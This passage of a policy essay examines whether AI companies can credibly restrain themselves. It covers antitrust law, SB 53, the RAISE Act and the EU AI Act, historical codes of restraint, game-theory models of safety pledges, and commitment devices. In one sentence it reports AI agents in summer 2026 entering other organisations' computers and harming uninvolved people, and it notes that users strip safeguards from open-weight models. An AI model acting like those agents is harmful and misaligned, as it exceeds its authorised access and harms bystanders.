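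A good safety argument does not exempt an agreement among competitors from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court reviewed a National Society of Professional Engineers rule that forbade members to compete on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to careless work and endanger the public. The Court refused to consider whether competition was good or bad, and said that an exception for dangerous goods and services would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute" (O'Keefe 2021, *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation*).

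O'Keefe looks for a narrow way around this. Courts have sometimes applied the more lenient rule of reason to the ethical codes of professions. One example is a medical code that told doctors not to associate professionally with practitioners whose methods had no scientific basis. He finds that a code has the best chance if it meets three conditions:

- A professional body issues it.
- It does not directly affect prices or the level of output.
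- It corrects a failure in the market, such as customers' inability to judge quality for themselves.

A professional body for AI engineers might therefore forbid its members to build unsafe AI, arguing that customers cannot tell whether a model is safe. O'Keefe claims only that there is a plausible argument for giving such a rule the more lenient review, not that the rule would be legal. The benefits would also have to go to customers, but the worst risks of AI fall on people who never bought it. A pacing agreement fits his conditions even less well, because a shared limit on training is much closer to a limit on output than a rule against defective products is.

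Antitrust law gives companies more freedom to act separately than together. Anthropic can delay its own model, and each company can admit evaluators without consulting the others. Holland & Knight suggests that companies would be safer if they funded safety research jointly while each decided its own timetable. The meetings on safety standards under the White House accord may also be easier to defend, because courts usually review private standard-setting more leniently. But none of these options gives all the companies a way to slow down at once, which the employees' letter said was missing. They would need a law or the government's permission to do that.

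### Laws with penalties

Laws now require some of what the companies had promised. Since 1 January 2026, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has required the largest developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a safety framework and follow it. They can change the framework, but must publish the new version and their reasons. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act regulates the riskiest general-purpose models directly, and companies can follow a voluntary code of practice to comply.

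| Law | In force | Main duties | Outside audit | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents | Not required | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Much the same, with incident reports within 72 hours | Not required | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
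| European Union, AI Act | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 | Test models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents | The code of practice calls for outside evaluation in many cases | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The American fines are small for companies of this size. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, a $1 million fine is 0.002 per cent of that revenue, while the European maximum would be $1.5 billion. A Californian case could still hurt a company by proving in public that it had broken its own rules.

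The duty to follow a published framework can also make companies promise less. A company that faces fines for breaking a promise has good reason to keep its more ambitious promises out of the document that the state can enforce. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. He thinks this shows that a company will give the authorities one document and use another "for real" if necessary, though Anthropic may simply have wanted its legal duties in one clear text.

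Amodei's proposed federal law would go well beyond these rules. It would require independent audits and embedded evaluators, and companies would have to assess a new frontier model's risks before training it, before using it internally and before releasing it. Authorities could stop training or release if a model posed unacceptable risks or its safeguards did not match its abilities. He published the proposal weeks before Democrats were due to take control of Congress, when new restrictions were becoming more likely. The timing is consistent with an attempt to pre-empt those restrictions. A company that only wanted to avoid regulation would be unlikely to propose letting officials halt its training runs, although Anthropic gives up nothing unless Congress passes the proposal.

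Congress may also decide whether the state laws stay in force. Some politicians want a federal law that would prevent states from making their own rules. Lotz quotes Amodei's view that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to demand more in most areas. If Congress overrode the states without adopting similar duties, Californian officials could no longer fine a company for ignoring its own safety framework, and the White House accord would not replace that penalty.

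## Whether the historical conditions hold for AI companies

Five conditions helped the earlier codes work. Members themselves suffered from the harm the code addressed, others noticed breaches quickly, the parties expected to keep dealing with each other, an outside authority backed the rule, and few important actors stayed outside it. The answers below are rough, since each covers many people and often many years. In the last column, "no" is the favourable answer.

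| Code | Did members suffer the harm themselves? | Did others see breaches quickly? | Did the parties expect to keep dealing? | Did an outside authority back the rule? | Did important actors stay unbound? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church peaces | Partly | Usually | Yes | Sometimes | Yes |
| Ransom of knights | Yes | Usually | Usually | Rarely | Sometimes |
| Privateers' contracts | Partly | Usually | Rarely | Yes | Few |
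| Duelling bans | Yes | Sometimes | Yes | Yes, often weakly | Sometimes |
| Responsible Care | Partly | Rarely | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nuclear operators' institute | Yes | Usually | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI commitments | Partly: an accident could hurt the developer, but much of the damage would fall on others | Rarely: outsiders cannot see most training or internal use | Uncertain: one company might gain a lasting lead | Partly: some laws carry fines, but the White House accord has no penalty | Yes: many foreign and open-weight developers have promised little |

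The nuclear operators' institute meets every condition in the table. The AI commitments look more like Responsible Care, which may have prevented some accidents but did not reduce pollution. But a code can survive without one of these conditions if something else replaces it. For example, privateers rarely met the same merchant captain twice, so they relied on hostages and courts instead of the prospect of future business.

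### Harm to outsiders and harm that lasts

Knights who spared each other still burned peasants' crops, because peasants could neither pay a large ransom nor retaliate. AI developers could treat outsiders similarly. The agents that entered other organisations' computers in the summer of 2026 harmed people who had no part in the developers' agreements and lacked the developers' means of retaliating.

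The comparison with peasants weakens as the harm grows. A developer's staff and their families could die in a pandemic that its model helped someone start, whereas a knight was fairly safe from the hunger he caused. Companies therefore have a stronger selfish reason to prevent the worst disasters than to prevent smaller harms to strangers. But they would bear only a small part of the harm from even a worldwide disaster, while keeping most of the profit from taking the risk.

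Some of this harm might also be irreversible. Other industries often accepted strict outside checks only after people had died. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives the example of American drug approval, which became compulsory only after the medicine sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937. Aviation is a partial exception. Industry leaders supported the Air Commerce Act of 1926 because they thought aeroplanes would not succeed commercially without federal safety standards, but the government raised those standards considerably after accidents such as the Grand Canyon crash of 1956. An industry that needs public trust in order to grow can therefore ask for rules before a disaster, but those rules may not be strict.

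### When one breach could settle the race

In the version of the repeated dilemma where a party got 20 for cheating alone, 3 for mutual restraint and 1 for mutual cheating, restraint was worthwhile only if the party valued the next round at least 89% as much as the present one. This calculation assumed that the others could always punish a cheater.

Suppose instead that a company that cheats has a chance w of gaining a lead that nobody can close. If it succeeds, it collects 20 in every later round as well. If it fails, it gets 1 a round, as before. Restraint is then worthwhile only if

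d ≥ 17 / (19(1 − w)).

| Chance that cheating gives a permanent lead (w) | Lowest d at which restraint pays |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 |
| 5% | 0.94 |
| 10% | 0.99 |
| 11% or more | None |

Once w passes about 10.5 per cent, even an infinitely patient company does better by cheating. If the prize were only 5, w would have to pass 50 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show that cheating can be the better choice even when it will probably fail. A company that wrongly believes it has a 15 per cent chance of gaining the lead will make the same choice, even if the lead is impossible.

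In the Wars of the Roses, too, the chance to remove a rival for good outweighed the custom of sparing noblemen.

The leading AI companies may have more reason to expect future dealings than this example suggests. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that cheated would probably soon face competitors again. If the cheating were detected early, rivals or a government could also respond before the cheater's lead became permanent. However, if AI systems speed up the development of their successors, a lead of a few months could become harder to close.

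### Developers outside the agreement

The oath at Beauvais bound a knight only towards others who had sworn it, so it left him free to fight those who had not. An AI company that agrees to restrain itself has a harder problem, because a developer outside the agreement can overtake it without attacking it.

Muhammad Amir, a security researcher at Deakin University, argues in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* that a coordinated pause is politically unrealistic because the United States and China would each have to slow down without being able to confirm that the other had. Nuclear inspectors can visit a facility that enriches uranium, but he points out that AI depends on data, algorithms, chips and skilled people spread across the world economy. He also notes that within a year of Washington tightening its controls on advanced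 chips, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was producing 7-nanometre chips for a Huawei phone.

Amir prefers restraints that benefit a country whatever its rivals do. One is a rule that a human must authorise any use of lethal force, because an army is in danger if its own machines escalate a conflict. Another is a direct line between governments for when an automated system raises an alarm. These restraints require little trust between rivals, but they only limit how armies use AI and would not slow the companies that build it.

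A pause can be useful even if some companies don't join it. If the companies in an agreement are a year ahead of everyone else, they can stop for six months without losing their lead. A two-year pause would be much harder to keep, and the members would also need to know how far behind the others were.

Open-weight developers, which publish their models' weights, cannot make everyone who downloads those weights follow a code the developers have signed. Some users will retrain the models to remove their safeguards.

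### Reputation, liability, customers and staff

Even without an enforceable agreement, AI companies have selfish reasons to be careful, including their shared reputation. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) warns that one careless developer could devastate the whole industry and bring on a new "AI winter", a period in which the industry shrinks because the public has lost trust in it. Chemical companies suffered similarly after Bhopal. But a shared reputation also encourages free riding, as it did among chemical companies, because a company that pays for safety shares the benefit with its competitors.

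The nuclear operators overcame this problem with help from their insurer. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) explains that a company had to join the operators' institute to belong to the industry's member-owned insurer. AI companies face some of the same peer pressure and depend on public trust, but they have no insurer that can make membership of a safety body a condition of cover. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* suggests that compulsory insurance could give an insurer this role, and that the companies might even earn more by avoiding an accident like Three Mile Island.

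Liability gives each company its own reason to be careful, but a company can lose no more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $50 billion has a one in a thousand chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the company's own expected loss is only $50 million, so it has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. Nuclear operators' liability is also limited. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) notes that the Price-Anderson Act, an American law of 1957, caps their liability for radiological damage at the maximum insurance available to the industry.

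Customers can punish failures they notice, such as an agent that ignores its instructions. They are much less likely to notice poorly protected model weights or a dangerous experiment inside the company. Many also want the most capable model, so they may reward the developer that moves fastest.

Staff know more than customers about what the company is doing, and their skills are scarce. Their pressure can change a policy, but the change may not last, as when Google abandoned its promise on weapons and surveillance. It is less likely to last if the people who cared most have left. An employee who resigns alone gives up influence and income while colleagues carry on, so a threat to leave is stronger when many people make it together.

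### A model of pledges with penalties

The promises themselves might also change what companies do. In laboratory experiments, people cooperate more after promising to. *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma* (2025) points out that this is hard to explain in theory, because a promise with no penalty leaves the reward for cheating unchanged. Much of the research has therefore added enforcement or reputation to the promise.

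*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) applies this idea to AI companies. In its model, two developers race for a prize B over an average of W rounds. A safe developer pays a cost c in each round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer avoids this cost and moves at a higher speed s. The faster developer wins the prize, and two equally fast developers share it. The developers also divide a smaller income b in each round, in proportion to their speeds. An unsafe developer has a probability p of suffering a disaster and losing everything it has gained.

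The average payoffs per round are:

- both safe: B/2W + b/2 − c for each
- one unsafe: (1 − p)(sB/W + sb/(s + 1)) for the unsafe developer, and b/(s + 1) − c for the safe one
- both unsafe: (1 − p)(sB/2W + b/2) for each

Han and colleagues mostly use 100 rounds, a prize of 10,000, a shared income of 4, a safety cost of 1 and an unsafe speed of 1.5. Those values give the following payoffs.

| Chance of disaster | Each, if both are safe | Unsafe developer facing a safe one | Safe developer facing an unsafe one | Each, if both are unsafe | What tends to spread |
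|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 51 | 121.9 | 0.6 | 61.6 | Unsafe work, which pays both more |
| 50% | 51 | 76.2 | 0.6 | 38.5 | Unsafe work, though both would prefer safety |
| 90% | 51 | 15.2 | 0.6 | 7.7 | Safe work |

At a risk of 50 per cent, the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. If one works safely, the other earns 76.2 by cheating and 51 by working safely too, but if both cheat, each earns only 38.5. With these values, the developers' private and joint interests conflict when the risk is between about 33 and 78 per cent. Han and colleagues assume that developers tend to copy whichever strategy earns more, so unsafe work takes over throughout this range.

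They then let the developers pledge before the race to work safely. The pledge takes effect only if both make it. A developer that pledges and then works unsafely loses speed as a punishment, while one that openly declines to pledge faces no penalty. Either an outside institution or the other developer can impose the punishment, but a developer that punishes its rival also loses some speed.

Developers can follow five strategies: pledge and keep their word, pledge and cheat, work safely without pledging, work unsafely without pledging, or keep their pledge and punish those that cheat. Developers that keep their pledges work unsafely if the other side refuses to pledge, so their restraint is mutual.

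When the risk is low, most simulated developers work unsafely without pledging, which the model treats as good for both developers. In the lower part of the range where interests conflict, developers that pledge to work safely and punish those that break the pledge do best. At higher risks, most developers work safely without a pledge. Punishing all unsafe work, including by developers that haven't pledged, can discourage it even where it is beneficial. Punishing only broken pledges avoids this, and also makes unsafe work less common in much of the range where both developers would prefer safety. When punishing is costly and less effective, some developers pledge but still work unsafely.

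The penalty in the model's main simulations is severe, cutting a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, half the speed of a safe rival. When Han and colleagues halved the institution's penalty, it did less to prevent unsafe work. Neither the White House accord nor the American state laws carry a comparable penalty. Han and colleagues call sanctions essential, so their result supports enforceable pledges more than the promises AI companies have made.

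The model also leaves out harm to the public, since in a disaster only the developer that took the risk loses its gains. At a risk of 20 per cent, two unsafe developers together earn about 21 more per round than two safe ones. If outsiders lost more than that on average, society would be better off with safe work, and letting developers decline the pledge would be a mistake. The model also assumes that somebody reliably discovers broken pledges. Han and colleagues analyse only two developers here, and their earlier work found that with more developers, the range in which safe work spreads by itself disappears.

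*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) put people in a similar race. Pairs chose between safe work, which moved them one step, and unsafe work, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices also raised a player's chance of a setback, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. The researchers had expected people to play more safely when the maximum was 90 per cent than when it was 60, but found no significant difference. Players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either.

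After their original predictions failed, the researchers looked for other patterns in the choices of 338 players. The clearest was that people were more likely to choose unsafe work right after their rival had. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but that effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. Other experiments need to confirm these patterns, since the researchers didn't predict them in advance. The players also had no boards or lawyers to restrain them, as companies do. Still, the results suggest that one careless developer could make others careless too.

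### Self-regulation without an outside certifier

A pledge also needs somebody to check it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assesses twenty ways to control AI models while people are using them, such as checking customers' identities, filtering answers and switching a model off. It rates how useful each method would be under four kinds of governance. A method is a "lever" if it would be central, and "blocked" if that kind of governance could not support it at all.

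| Who governs | Levers | Supporting | Irrelevant | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One country's government | 7 | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| Several governments by agreement | 5 | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| AI companies, without independent certification | 1 | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| Cloud platforms and model marketplaces | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 |

Self-regulation was the weakest approach. The only method available under it was for companies to agree to make their models' written reasoning visible. Three other methods, all technical ways of proving how a model ran, were blocked because someone independent has to vouch for the proofs. Companies that write and check their own rules cannot credibly do that.

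Part of this result follows from Ansari's definition, which excludes any industry body with accredited laboratories or independent auditors. He says including one could raise the score. He also rated each arrangement's methods himself, and no second person checked the ratings. The comparison covers only models in use, so it does not measure how well companies could limit training. The White House accord calls for outside auditors, but if a company can choose a friendly one, the accord may still be close to the arrangement Ansari rated lowest.

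Cloud platforms did best because they control customers' access to models and can refuse a request or close an account without waiting for a court. The platforms are private companies too, so self-regulation is weak more because companies lack power over anyone who does not agree than because enforcement is private. But the platforms cannot control a model that someone runs on their own computer.

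### Promises from someone who may become too strong

Han and colleagues assume that somebody can always punish a cheat. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider what happens if a state that promises restraint might become too powerful to punish. Other governments might fear that the United States will use powerful AI to threaten their survival, and might attack first to prevent it. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince them that it would hold back. They stress that AI may not be able to give a country such an overwhelming advantage, but a government could go to war merely because it feared one.

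They warn that a penalty that looks large today may seem trivial to a country that AI has made much richer and stronger. They also warn that intentions can change, either because new leaders take over or because power changes the old ones. Both problems could apply to a company. Anthropic has already withdrawn its pledge to pause, and a company's board, investors or chief executive may change before the company has to keep its promise.

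Patell and Guest then compare the kinds of cost that a state could accept to make its promise believable:

- **A cost it pays only if it breaks its word**, such as damage to its reputation. In their model this works only if the cost is at least as large as the gain from domination.
- **A cost it pays whatever it does later.** This does little to reassure others, because an aggressive state would also pay it to avoid an attack and then break its promise once it was strong enough.
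- **A cost it pays now and recovers by keeping its word.** For example, a country could keep many of its AI chips abroad and use them remotely, knowing that the host could seize or destroy them if it broke its promise.

The chips would work much like the two Frenchmen whom Captain Ayreau handed over as hostages. Patell and Guest warn that the parties would have to agree on the size of the deposit and when to return it, and that a very powerful owner might take it back by force. They think a stronger guarantee would be to make the harmful act impossible, for example by building AI systems that refuse to help with it. But developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably. Other countries would also need to know that no secret model existed, which might require tracking large numbers of chips.

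If the same reasoning applies to companies, Anthropic loses the six weeks of its delay whatever it does later. The delay may have made its next model safer, but rivals can learn little from it about what Anthropic would do with a permanent lead, because a company that planned to exploit one would also want to look careful beforehand. A large deposit that Anthropic would forfeit for breaking an agreed limit would be better evidence.

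Companies have one advantage over states in making credible promises. No court can reliably force the United States to keep a promise to China, but an American court can fine an American company, and the government can stop it from operating. A company can therefore make its promises legally binding, as privateers' owners did when they posted bonds. This advantage would shrink if the company became too important for the government to punish.

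Patell and Guest are more hopeful about cases where rivals are uncertain. If other countries doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, or that the United States would abuse it, imperfect guarantees might reassure them enough to prevent a war. Competing companies might likewise accept an agreement without complete proof if each expected to lose only a little by being wrong.

### What a handful of cases can show

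Restraint is easy to undercount because a weapon that nobody builds may leave only a proposal in an archive, instead of factories, victims and treaties. Edward Teller, a designer of the American hydrogen bomb, proposed a ten-gigaton bomb, hundreds of thousands of times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. Most of the thirty or more nuclear weapons programmes that governments started or considered ended without a bomb. People may also assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked, even if its developers gave it up because of danger, cost or a treaty.

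These cases count against the view that competitors always build whatever might give them an advantage. They are weaker evidence that AI companies will stop, because officials often cancelled projects over expense or political infighting. A government could also quietly end a programme that earned no money during development, whereas AI companies can sell each new model while they work on the next.

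The lesson drawn from history can also depend on which cases are chosen. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) uses three cases, from consumer products, energy and the internet. Its example of tobacco companies suppressing independent research supports a rule that companies should publish what they know. The example of the nuclear operators' institute supports nearly the opposite rule, since the institute kept its inspection reports secret so that employees would speak frankly. Both rules may be right in their own setting, because tobacco companies had no expert inspectors watching them, while nuclear operators had to satisfy both the institute and a regulator that could close their plants.

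The seven codes in the table have similar limits. They come mostly from western Europe and the United States, and they left enough records for historians to study. Five conditions could combine in 32 ways even if every answer were yes or no, so seven cases cannot show how much each condition matters. The nuclear operators' institute has the best answers, but there are no plants outside it for comparison, so its effect on safety remains uncertain.
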